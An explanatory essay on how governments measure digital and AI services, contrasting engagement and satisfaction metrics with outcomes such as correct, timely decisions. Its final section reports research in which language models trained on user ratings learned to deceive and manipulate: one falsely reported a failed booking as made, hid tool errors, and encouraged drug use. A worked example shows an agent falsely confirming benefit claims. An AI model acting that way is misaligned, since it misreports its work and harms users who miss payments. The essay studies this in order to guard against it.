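# Engagement and satisfaction metrics in government AI services, and whether they serve citizens

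## What governments measure in digital services, and what citizens need from them

Governments deal with individuals largely through benefits, tax and identity agencies. A benefits agency decides who is entitled to payments such as pensions, unemployment support or help with food, then calculates and pays them. A tax agency works out what a person owes, collects it and refunds any overpayment. An identity agency checks people's identities and gives them a document or login they can use to prove who they are. A household often depends on all three, since a benefit claim may begin with a login and use income figures from the tax agency.

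Many of these agencies now use AI systems to deal with the public. Some are information chatbots, such as GOV.UK Chat in Britain. Singapore was testing one in August 2026, and its makers said it was not a replacement for helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). The same month, 최 (2026) reported in *국민주권, AI로 구현… 행안부, 'AI 민주정부' 실현 본격화* that South Korea's government plans to have AI answer citizens' enquiries at any hour, all year. The US tax and social security agencies use voicebots, which talk to callers. Agents, a newer type, file requests on a person's behalf, as Ukraine's Diia.AI does.

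Agencies judge digital services partly by measures that businesses developed for their own use: how many people visit, how they rate the service, how long they wait, and how many calls staff no longer have to take. An agency may be able to improve all of these numbers without making better decisions on people's claims. Testing whether this happens requires knowing why governments adopted these measures and defining what citizens need precisely enough to check the measures against it.

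### How commercial measures entered government

The United States deliberately borrowed its approach to customer service from business. *Setting Customer Service Standards*, part of the 1993 report of the National Performance Review, a federal reform programme under Vice President Al Gore, begins by observing that veterans and retirees cannot take their business elsewhere. It argues that monopolies have little sensitivity to their customers, so agencies must choose to do what competition forces a good business to do, which is to ask people what they want, promise something specific and publish the results. Its model was Federal Express, which promised delivery by 10:30 the next morning. Four years earlier, Congress's auditors had found that staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, gave a wrong answer to one in three taxpayers who called with a question. By 1993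 the IRS had raised its accuracy to 88 percent.

In September 1993, *Executive Order 12862* (Clinton, 1993) set the standard for federal services at "equal to the best in business". It also directed agencies to use customer satisfaction data when judging managers and allocating resources. American agencies have therefore had instructions to use satisfaction data in their decisions, as well as to report it, for more than thirty years.

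British ministers put more weight on cost. The *Government Digital Strategy* (2013) reports that public services lag behind private ones, with 74 percent of people using the internet for car insurance but only 51 percent using it to renew their car tax. It says an online transaction could cost a twentieth as much as one by telephone and a fiftieth as much as one face to face. It estimates that moving central government's services online would save £1.7 to £1.8 billion a year, not counting the cost of the move. Of that, £1.1 to £1.3 billion would go to the government directly and the rest to users through lower charges.

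The Government Digital Service, the unit that sets standards for British government websites, chose four indicators to go with this programme. *Measuring success*, its guidance for the teams that run services, defines them:

- User satisfaction is the percentage of users who are satisfied with their experience.
- Completion rate is the percentage of transactions that users successfully complete.
- Digital take-up is the percentage of users who choose the digital service over other channels.
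- Cost per transaction is what the government pays each time someone completes the task.

Government Digital Service's *Beating performance anxiety* (2013) gives three purposes for its four indicators: improving users' experience, lowering running costs and moving people to the digital channel. The indicators were meant to be simple and to use data that was easy to collect. Graham Hill, a commenter on the post, objected that all four described the supplier's output rather than the citizen's result, and that a department could raise digital take-up just by making the alternative hard to use. A team member replied that measuring public value was essential but had not been the aim of the standard.

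Central government services must still publish the four indicators under point 10 of the Service Standard, *Define what success looks like and publish performance data* (2019), so that people can compare services and see how well public money is spent. *Data you must publish* calls for new figures at least monthly. For a few years the government also used similar figures as an explicit target, promising that 50 of its 75 most important services would reach a "great" standard by 2025, up from about 15 percent of them. In Trendall's *Drive to create ‘great’ government services will measure usability and efficiency* (2023), the head of the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which ran the scheme, said it was taking best practice from the private sector. According to CDDO's *What makes a service great* (2023), people who have just paid a penalty rate the service low however well it worked,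 so its assessors adjusted for that.

British practice is changing slowly. Government Digital Service's *Measuring how digital services perform* describes a performance framework from September 2025 and a plan for departments to start sharing "outcome-based data" in August 2026, with ministers answerable for the results. The Service Standard is also being revised. Government Digital Service's *Evolving the Service Standard for the future of public services* (2026) acknowledges that teams find the current standard hard to apply to services that span several organisations and channels. The revision is at an early stage, and the current standard remains in force as the baseline.

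The main current US rule is *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025), section 280 of Circular A-11 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It defines customer experience as the public's "perceptions of and overall satisfaction with" its dealings with an agency, and gives measures of it the same importance as financial and operational ones. Agencies with large or high-impact public services must survey people after a transaction, follow OMB's survey guidelines and submit the results every quarter for publication. OMB also asks agencies to keep improving outcomes, but the section does not require a quarterly figure for them.

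Two US laws apply private-sector ideas of customer service to government. The *21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act* (2018) required agencies to list offline services they could move online in a way that "decreases cost, increases digital conversion rates, and improves customer experience". In online retail, a conversion rate is the share of visitors who buy. The official explanation in *Requirements for delivering a digital-first public experience* is that people expect government to match their favourite consumer websites and apps. The *Taxpayer First Act* (2019) required the IRS to write a customer service strategy that adopts suitable private-sector practices, such as telephone callbacks, and includes metrics to track progress.

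Both laws cover more than commerce, though. The 2018 act requires agencies to keep an offline option for people who cannot use the digital one, and the 2019 act opens with a provision for an independent appeals office. Official enthusiasm for customer vocabulary has also cooled. Forrester's *CX Is MIA In This Year’s PMA* points out that the president's management agenda of December 2025 uses neither "customer experience" nor "customer service", although OMB had already set the survey deadlines for 2026.

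All of this evidence is about reporting and management. Neither section 280 nor the British publishing rules mention training an AI model on the scores, and finding out whether anyone does so would require separate evidence.

### Five kinds of measure

Engagement metrics measure use, such as active users, sessions, questions asked, time spent and return visits. When GOV.UK, the British government's single website, opened in 2012, its team counted a visit to a guide as a success if the reader stayed for at least seven seconds or clicked on a link or section heading, according to the Government Digital Service's *The history of performance measurement on GOV.UK*. The seven-second threshold could exclude people who left at once, but a visit would still count as a success if someone spent ten minutes on the wrong guide.

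Satisfaction scores measure the share of users who rate a service well, through surveys, star ratings or thumbs up. The British indicator and OMB's post-transaction surveys are both examples. In 2017 the GOV.UK team tried to relate all its work to one question it asked visitors, "Have you found what you're looking for?" This comes a little closer to the purpose of the visit, but the answer still depends on visitors knowing whether what they found was right.

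Deflection means handling a contact without a member of staff, whether or not the person's problem was solved. A typical measure is the share of calls that a voicebot completes alone, and digital take-up is closely related. Fewer calls can be very good for citizens. In 2010 the British tax authority, HMRC, judged that about 35 percent of the calls to its contact centres were avoidable, at a cost of £75 million a year. It then changed its processes, letters and forms, and the avoidable share fell to around 26 percent. Those callers presumably no longer had a reason to ring. But a drop in calls looks the same in the statistics when people still have a reason to ring and cannot get through.

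Savings are the simplest kind, money that the agency no longer spends. Cost per transaction is the standing example.

An outcome measure records what happened to the person's case, such as whether a correct payment arrived on time. The idea is as old as government's borrowing of commercial metrics. The 1993 review proposed one-stop career centres that would be judged partly by their number of visitors, on the theory that a busy centre must be serving people well. It also proposed the better measures of whether visitors found jobs, kept them and earned more.

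Completion rate is hard to classify in this scheme. It resembles an outcome because it records whether people finish a form, but it doesn't cover the decision that follows. In the British guidance's example, 2,000 people start a transaction and 1,000 finish, so the completion rate is 50 percent. It would still be 50 percent even if the agency then wrongly refused 200 of the 1,000.

### What a citizen needs, and what other citizens need

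From here on, "the citizen's interest" means a correct decision, made on time, with little burden and a real chance to contest it. An agency can check each of these against its own cases.

A decision is correct when it gives the person what the law provides, in the right amount. An agency makes an exclusion error when it refuses or loses someone who is entitled, and the opposite error when it pays someone who is not. It can also demand money that nobody owes, as happened on a large scale under Australia's Robodebt scheme. The obvious test is to have independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases again and count how often their decisions differ from the originals. Correctness has little to do with whether the person is pleased, since someone who is rightly refused may still be angry.

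Timeliness is measured from the request to the payment or final answer, so a chatbot's instant reply does not count as the end point. In 1993, the IRS promised to mail refunds within 40 days of a paper return and to send them within 14 days of an electronic return with direct deposit. Anyone could check these promises by counting the days. Speed is not always the right goal. The British team that designed the four indicators made an exception for applications for a lasting power of attorney, which lets people appoint someone to make decisions for them in future, because applicants should think carefully at each stage.

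Administrative burden is the learning, paperwork and stress of dealing with the state. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) draws on the social policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who observe that these burdens hinder eligible people and affect disadvantaged people most. Automation can add to the burden. Online benefits systems save money partly by having applicants type in their own details and scan their own documents, work that caseworkers used to do with them. The agency no longer pays for that work, and nobody records the time applicants spend on it.

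Shorey takes an example of poor service from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Indiana replaced career caseworkers' interviews with self-service data entry and a call centre in its health cover and food assistance programmes. The new staff were too inexperienced to handle complex calls and could not keep up with millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50 percent. That figure alone does not show how many denials were wrong, but Shorey describes the remaining state employees burning out as they corrected the mistakes.

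A government can measure the burden its services place on citizens. The British strategy of 2013 put the cost of an hour spent dealing with government at £14.70 for the average citizen, and used that figure to argue for digital services. A government could apply the same figure to the hours that a digital service adds.

To contest a decision, people need reasons they can understand, access to their file, and a reviewer who can change the result. The Taxpayer First Act provides a version of each. It sets up an appeals office inside the IRS with its own chief, and the office's staff can get legal advice from lawyers who had no part in the case. When the IRS denies certain taxpayers a referral to that office, it must explain in writing how the facts led to the denial. Individuals with incomes up to $400,000 can see the unprivileged parts of their file at least ten days before an appeals conference.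 A low number of appeals is hard to interpret, because people may be content with their decisions or may not know that they can challenge them. Governments would learn more by measuring how often appeals succeed and how many people with a wrong decision ever appeal.

Other citizens also have a stake in every case because they pay for the system. They want it to run cheaply and to pay only those who qualify. Title II of the Taxpayer First Act deals at length with thieves who claim refunds in other people's names, and the White House issued a memorandum on preventing improper payments in August 2025. Savings and prevented fraud are therefore legitimate things to measure. The interests of applicants and taxpayers often coincide, since a correct decision serves both and an error takes staff time to fix.

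They conflict mainly where a check that catches fraud also catches honest people. In an invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 applicants are fraudsters, and a check stops 90 percent of the fraudsters and 3 percent of everyone else. It stops 1,800 fraudulent claims and 2,940 honest ones. An agency that reports all 4,740 blocked claims as fraud prevented has mislabelled most of them. Whether the check is worth having depends on the sums at stake and on how quickly the 2,940 honest applicants can get the mistake corrected, which is one more reason to include contestability in the definition.

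### Proxies, targets and people who cannot leave

Most of the measures above are proxy metrics, which are easy to count and stand in for goals that are hard to measure. Using them is acceptable, since re-examining a sample of benefit decisions takes months of skilled work, while a survey result arrives the same day. A proxy works as long as whatever usually raises the number also advances the goal.

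Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Before there is a target, an agency's digital take-up rises mostly because its website got better, so the figure is some indication of the website's quality. Once managers need the figure to rise, they look for the easiest ways to raise it, and some of these do nothing for the underlying goal or damage it. The same thing happens without any cheating when a manager tries several changes and keeps those that raise the figure.

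A worked example of Hill's objection about digital take-up shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people are entitled to a benefit and each needs one contact to claim it. Sixty claim online and 40 by telephone. The 2013 strategy cites a survey of 120 local councils that put the average cost at 15 pence for a web contact and £2.83 for a telephone call. If the agency improves its online form, 10 of the callers switch to it. If it shortens its telephone hours instead, 20 callers give up.

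| | At the start | Better online form | Shorter telephone hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim online | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Claim by telephone | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Digital take-up | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Average cost per contact | £1.22 | £0.95 | £0.82 |

The better form raises digital take-up and lowers cost, and everybody gets their money, so these proxies match the citizen's interest. The shorter hours also improve both indicators, but a fifth of the people get nothing. User satisfaction might not reveal this, because a survey at the end of the transaction never reaches those who gave up earlier. Take-up in its older sense, the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it, does reveal it, because it falls from 100 to 80 percent. That measure is not among the four compulsory indicators.

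People who use a public service usually have no other provider. For this reason, *Measure performance*, from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), warns service teams about commercial survey methods such as Net Promoter Score, which is based on how likely customers are to recommend a company. Such scores assume that people came by choice or could go elsewhere. A company can also check its ratings against its sales and the number of customers who stay or leave. A benefits office lacks that check because its claimants come back whatever they think of it.

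The American reformers of 1993 started from the same fact and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that agencies should ask users what they think because those users are captive. Agencies should collect complaints from people who cannot leave, since these are among the few signals they get. But they should not read a good score the way a company does, as evidence that people would choose the service again. For services that enforce rules, DTA suggested asking instead whether people felt fairly treated and whether things happened as officials had told them they would.

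The other departure is that a benefits agency saves money when an entitled person gives up, whereas a company loses a sale when a customer does. The agency avoids paying for both the contact and the benefit. If the benefit in the example is worth £1,000 a year, the 20 who gave up reduce public spending by £20,000. That is far more than the better form could save, and in a budget it looks the same as a gain in efficiency. This is true whether or not officials want people to fail. Tax agencies, by contrast, have mixed incentives. A taxpayer who never claims a refund saves the treasury money, but one who gives up on filing a return may cost it some. The 1993 review estimated that a 1 percent rise in voluntary compliance would bring in $7 billion a year. A tax agency therefore has a financial reason to make filing easy, which a benefits agency lacks when it designs a claim form.

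## Why heavy use of a public service need not mean that it helps

Commercial platforms count clicks, visits and minutes because these are easy to record, and because they assume that people spend time on what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. If it held for public services, a government could treat a rise in chatbot sessions as a sign that citizens benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail even when a platform has no wish to exploit anyone.

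They compare the platform to a host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine. The host means well in both cases but cannot tell them apart from how much the guest ate.

### A model of use and benefit

In the model, a person on a platform sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. Two "selves" decide whether to go on. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item. The reflective self looks ahead and weighs the visit against other ways of spending the time, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. Four numbers describe the situation:

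- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the person could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person moves on to the next one without deciding to. The paper's name for this is "moreishness".

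A visit then has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase only the impulsive self keeps the person there. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the person W. Adding the phases together gives two formulas:

Average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

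Average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this before the visit. If the net benefit would be negative, the person stays away, and both figures are zero.

The platform can observe the first quantity but not the second. This matters because visits get longer both when people find more of what they came for (a higher q) and when they find it harder to leave (a higher p). The table shows worked examples for some invented designs, with W set to 1.

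| Design | p | q | v | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 1.6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Takes longer, gives less per item | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 | 1 |

At the starting point, people view five items and gain 0.6 from each, for a total benefit of 3. The very moreish design adds three items they did not want, each of which reduces the benefit by 1, so the net benefit falls to zero. Its visits are as long as those of the design that holds real interest, so a platform that looks only at length would rate the two equally. If p rose further, to 0.8, the net benefit would be −1 and people would stop coming. A platform that raised p in small steps would therefore see visits lengthen steadily until its users suddenly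 quit.

The platform in this model earns nothing from longer visits. It tries to make its users as well off as it can, but it still picks the last row of the table because 10 is the highest number it can observe. The model is relevant to governments because an agency with no advertisers or shareholders can make the same mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the most used design is worse for people than the best one, it has either a higher p, or a higher q together with a lower v. The last row of the table is an example of the second case. The impulsive self plays no part there, and people stay longer because it takes them longer to get what they came for. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

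Engagement can also be a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. The design that maximises use is then close to the best one for users, and the paper gives a limit on how much they can lose. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, that v always lies within 0.05 of 1.6, and that visits under the best design average five items. Choosing by use alone then reduces people's benefit by at most about 0.59, compared with a benefit of 3 at the starting point above. In some mixed cases, more moreish content is also more enjoyable, and use and benefit rise together only up to a point.

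A platform needs other information to find out which case it is in. It could survey a few users to learn whether longer visits leave them better off, or check whether fewer people are visiting while those who remain stay longer.

### The Twitter audit of 2023

The main field test of this idea took place on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ordered each user's timeline by predicting which tweets the person would reply to, share or linger on. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared that ordering with a chronological one. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the test after seeing the results.

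The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected, and hid from view, the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, answering questions about the emotions in each tweet, its politics, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

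Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm were angrier than those in the chronological timeline by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets differed from one another). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel worse about that side. When asked what they wanted to see, participants rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

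This supports the model, though less strongly than a summary might suggest. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. Use and stated preference differed for political tweets and agreed weakly for others. This fits the view that engagement is misleading for some kinds of content but not for others. The sample was also younger than Twitter's users overall, and the study covered a single point in time.

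It is also unclear whether the harm lasts. Milli and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on people's hostility towards the other political side, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. When the Twitter researchers re-ranked tweets by participants' stated preferences, the result was less angry, partisan and hostile. But the fall in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing readers fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own.

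### Repeat contact and failure demand

Few people stay on a tax site because they enjoy it. For most public services p must be close to zero, so there is little reason to worry that the user's impulsive self is hooked. The other case in the proof, in which people stay longer because the task takes longer, fits government much better.

Unlike a stream of videos, a public service provides nearly all of its value at the end. If a correct payment is worth B to someone, and each contact takes time and trouble worth W to that person, then the net benefit after n contacts is B − nW. Every extra contact raises the usage figures but leaves the person worse off by W. The British government values an hour of a citizen's time at £14.70, so one half-hour contact takes up time worth £7.35, and five take up time worth £36.75.

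In the model, people who would lose by visiting a platform stay away, and its managers eventually notice the drop in use. Public services lack this check because taxpayers and benefit claimants usually have nowhere else to go, so use can keep rising long after an agency has made its service worse.

The British management writer John Seddon called this kind of repeat contact failure demand, meaning demand that arises because an organisation failed to do something, or to do it right, the first time. In 2010 HMRC judged that about 35 percent of its calls were avoidable, which is close to an estimate of failure demand. The next table compares two invented chatbots, each serving 100 people with one problem apiece. With chatbot A, 90 people ask once and 10 ask twice, and everyone gets a solution. With chatbot B, 40 people ask once, 30 ask twice, and 30 ask five times, 10 of whom then give up.

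| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| People who use it | 100 | 100 |
| Questions asked | 110 | 250 |
| Questions per person | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| People who come back | 10 | 60 |
| Solved at first contact | 90 | 40 |
| Solved in the end | 100 | 90 |

Chatbot B matches or beats chatbot A on every engagement metric. It receives more than twice as many questions and has six times as many returning users. If some of the return visits fall in later months, it will also have more monthly active users over the year, because the same person is counted again in each month. Only the last two rows show that B is the worse service, and an agency cannot fill them in from a log of visits.

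Some repeat contact is a good sign. A person who got a clear answer about childcare support may come back later to ask about a passport. An agency therefore needs to know how often people return about the same matter. This requires linking contacts to cases, which can conflict with privacy. South Korea's AI Government24, a chat service for finding and requesting public services, masks personal details as people type them and destroys them when the conversation ends. This protection is sensible, but it probably makes it harder for officials to notice when someone asks the same question repeatedly.

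### South Korea's usage figures

AI Government24 is a good example of how governments publicise such services. The interior ministry began piloting it on 9 March 2026 as part of Government24, the portal where Koreans request official documents and look for benefits. After about three months it had 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million queries, according to a ministry briefing reported by 한 (2026) in *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화*. The official in charge called it the government AI service that the public uses most. The ministry gave the same totals when it said that the pilot had become a model case of AI in the public sector, according to 최 (2026) in *등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝…대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입*.

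The totals come to 1.07 queries per user, which is hard to interpret. It could mean that nearly everybody got what they needed at the first attempt. It could also mean that the ministry counts a person again at each visit, so that someone who came back five times would appear as five apparently satisfied users with one query each. One reason to suspect the second is that the pilot's count of "users" exceeds the number of people who use Government24, which 이데일리's *2500만 국민 쓰는 정부24 정보 유출…행안위 국감 "공지 딱 30일만" 질타* (2026), an article about a data leak at the portal, puts at 25 million.

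The ministry also released figures that are more useful than the totals. People typed keywords, mostly the name of a service, in 93 percent of queries and wrote a sentence in only 7 percent, so an ordinary search box could have handled what most users were doing. It found that 18.7 percent left while waiting for an answer. People who wanted a particular document often gave up after six seconds, while those looking for benefits tended to wait longer, so the ministry planned faster replies for the first group. This is a sound use of engagement data, because leaving early is direct evidence that the wait was too long and faster replies harm nobody.

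The figure closest to an outcome is the share of the AI's recommendations that led to the application stage, 54.9 percent. The ministry took this as evidence that the service goes beyond giving information and connects people with actual administration. The figure measures more than visits, but people who reach the application stage may still not apply or receive the right benefit. The remaining 45.1 percent could include recommendations to people who rightly saw that they did not qualify, as well as to people who were entitled to the benefit but got lost in the process.

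From the end of 2026, the ministry plans to let people obtain documents such as a resident registration extract by talking to an AI agent instead of filling in a form. This would save effort for someone who needs the extract today. But many people need it only because another office asks for it, and they would not need it if that office could check the record itself. Giving offices that access would be the better reform, even though people would then use the AI service less.

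### Free agents for everyone, with monthly targets

A second Korean programme, the science ministry's "AI for All", sets explicit targets for use. It will offer every resident a free AI agent that can make bookings and payments and apply for public services. Three groups of companies, led by the telecoms firms SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which owns the country's dominant messaging app, are building competing versions. The project aims for at least 10 million monthly active users (박, 2026, *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*). Kakao alone wants 5 million by December 2026 and 10 million by the end of 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*).

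The ministry also considered expected use when it chose the companies. A first round examined their technology. In the second, the ministry gave 50 of 100 points for convenience and the company's strategy for winning and keeping users, 30 for quality and stability, and 20 for helping the domestic AI industry, according to 서, 안 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] '모두의 AI' 5개사 서류평가 통과…SKT·KT·카카오·이스트소프트·제논*. The top group received 256 advanced AI chips from the state and the other two received 128 each, as 안 and 정 (2026) report in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. From 2027 the government also intends to help pay for running the services. A persuasive plan for keeping users could therefore help a company win public resources before anyone had used its service.

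Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said that ease of access, frequency of use and actual help in daily life matter most. A Kakao executive told 정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스* that the company wants to take older people all the way from hearing about a benefit to receiving it. That outcome would be worth measuring, but the interview gives a number only for monthly users, which the executive explained in commercial terms. He said that Korean mobile services struggle to grow unless they pass a million users early on, and that the early growth of Kakao's payment service suggested 5 million was within reach.

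A monthly target fits poorly with what citizens need from government. Most people file one tax return a year and claim a pension once in their lives. To bring them back every month, a service needs other features, and the three companies are preparing many. *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026) describes an SK Telecom agent that telephones restaurants, and a KT assistant that compares air conditioners on a shopping site and can turn a character into a 3D model with related merchandise. Once a public agent also sells things and entertains, p may no longer be close to zero, and the first half of the Kleinberg model becomes relevant again. How far this will go is uncertain, since in mid-October 2026 the services were still in closed testing, with a public launch planned for December.

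In fairness, AI for All is partly an industrial policy. The government wants Koreans to use Korean models, and it wants to open a market for the firms that make them. For that purpose monthly users are close to being the goal itself, so the target is a reasonable one. The danger lies in reporting the same number as evidence that citizens are getting better public services. SK Telecom's approach shows how the two goals could drift apart: it plans to release its agent quickly and improve it by watching how customers react. Customers react promptly to a clumsy restaurant booking. They may not discover for months that they missed a benefit. (Improving a product in this way need not involve training a model on user feedback.)

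### When reach is a fair goal

Use still matters, because a service cannot help people who don't use it, and many people never receive what the law gives them because they have never heard of it. On the old Government24, people had trouble finding a benefit unless they knew its official name. During the pilot, a 70-year-old who lived alone asked, with a spelling mistake, what the government could offer, and the AI suggested care services and jobs for older people and led on to the applications. People aged 60 and over wrote full sentences in 8.7 percent of their queries, which was more often than average, and people under 20 also did so more often than average. Official vocabulary had plausibly kept these groups out, and more use by them is very likely an improvement.

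Governments can also contact people who have not asked for help. The city of Bucheon used automated AI calls to tell vulnerable residents about welfare programmes, and applications rose afterwards, according to smartcity.go.kr (2026). An application does not always lead to a payment, but people who did not know about a programme could not have applied for it. SK Telecom's plan to let people reach its agent by ordinary phone call or text message would likewise open the service to those who find apps difficult. From 2027 the interior ministry intends to offer a single AI service that includes benefit alerts and tells people what they may need before they ask, as 박 (2026) reports in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*.

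The reply justifies counting how many different people a service reaches, but gives much less support for counting how often they return. Even a count of people can mislead without information about who they are. Suppose that 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit and 600 already receive it. One app attracts 500 users, all of whom already receive the benefit, so take-up stays at 60 percent. Another attracts 200 users, all from the 400 who were missing out, and half of them claim successfully. Take-up then rises to 70 percent, even though the second app has fewer users.

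## What happens when a model is trained on users' approval

When the Korean interior ministry saw how many people left AI Government24 while waiting for an answer, it planned faster replies. Officials interpreted the figure and decided what to change. This is the mildest way for users' reactions to shape an AI system, because officials can also read complaints and ignore a score they don't trust.

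The pressure is stronger when a team runs two versions of a chatbot side by side and keeps the one with the better ratings (an A/B test). The team doesn't need to know why users preferred the winner, so it may adopt a flaw along with an improvement. Training on user feedback goes further by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its replies, so that it gives more of the answers users rate well. An A/B test can only choose between versions someone has already built, whereas training can produce ways of pleasing users that no developer thought of.

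### How thumbs up and down change a model

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. They then adapted a training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only replies marked as good or bad. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same question, and users who click a thumb don't do that. Each round of the procedure has five steps:

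1. The current model holds a large number of conversations with users.
2. The users rate its replies, and each conversation gets the average of its ratings.
3. The developer keeps the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. From 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. KTO goes through these examples once, making replies like the good ones more probable and replies like the bad ones less probable.
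5. The updated model goes back to step 1.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. At no step does anyone check whether a reply was true.

The users were simulated. A second language model read each reply from the user's point of view and rated it from 1 to 10. Tests on real people would have been costly and, given the subject matter, hard to justify. The conversations began from about 128,000 invented situations in four settings:

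- In therapy chats, a person describes a problem such as gambling or drug use and wants approval for giving in to it.
- In booking requests, a person asks for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, and the booking system fails.
- In requests for advice, a person is unsure about a harmful step, such as skipping essential medication.
- In political questions, a person reveals an opinion and asks for the model's view.

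Before the training, the model behaved well except on some requests for advice. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and theft, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and endorsing extreme political views. The researchers saw the same pattern in the Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies, and the booking system always failed. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic. They wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge from ordinary training on ratings, and their results don't show how often it would happen with real users.

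### The booking that never happened

The booking assistant is the most relevant case for government because it resembles the agents that now file requests for citizens. When the booking tool fails, it returns an error message that the user cannot see, and the assistant has to decide what to tell the user. In one transcript published by Williams and colleagues, the error message included an instruction not to give false information. The trained assistant still told the user that it had booked a table for two on Friday 13 September at 7:30 pm.

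This happened because simulated users tended to mark the assistant down when it mentioned an error and to rate it well when it reported success. The assistant also learned other ways to avoid mentioning the error, sometimes questioning whether the user should book at all and sometimes carrying on as if it had never tried to make the booking. When the researchers had the assistant write out its reasoning before replying, it stopped inventing confirmations but still left out the error.

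In a talk about the experiments in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll points out that only some users in the therapy setting reward harmful replies, whereas anyone can fall for a false report of a booking because nobody can check it at the time. Benefit claimants are in the same position, since they cannot check the agency's system. Asking them to be more sceptical would not help much, but it would probably help if the claims system sent them a receipt directly, without going through the model.

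Suppose, for example, an AI agent has 10,000 conversations with people who want to submit a benefits claim, and the submission fails in 500 of them for technical reasons. In the other 9,500, 80 percent of people give a thumbs up. In the 500 failures, the agent can either admit the problem and explain what to do next, or falsely say "your claim was submitted".

| | Agent admits the failure | Agent says the claim was submitted |
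|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up that day, among the 500 | 150 (30%) | 400 (80%) |
| Claim arrives in time after all | 400 (80%) | 50 (10%) |
| Person misses a payment weeks later | 100 (20%) | 450 (90%) |
| Satisfaction across all 10,000 conversations | 77.5% | 80% |

The false answer raises the satisfaction score by 2.5 points and makes 350 more people miss a payment. A team that compared the two versions by ratings alone would keep the one that gives the false answer.

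Training could produce the false answer even if the agent rarely gave it at first. Suppose the agent falsely confirms 1 percent of failed submissions and, for simplicity, that after each round the model reproduces the mix of replies that earned a thumbs up. (Williams and colleagues also tried a variant that learned only from the best conversations, with similar results.) A false confirmation is about 2.7 times (80/30) as likely to earn a thumbs up as an honest reply, so the odds of a false confirmation grow by that factor each round. The share of failed submissions that are falsely confirmed rises from 1 percent to 2.6 percent after one round, 16 percent after three, 58 percent after five and 91 percent after seven.

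If the agency used the same training method but instead picked its good examples from conversations after which the claim arrived in time, one round would reduce the odds of a false confirmation by a factor of eight. The share of false confirmations would then be about 0.1 percent.

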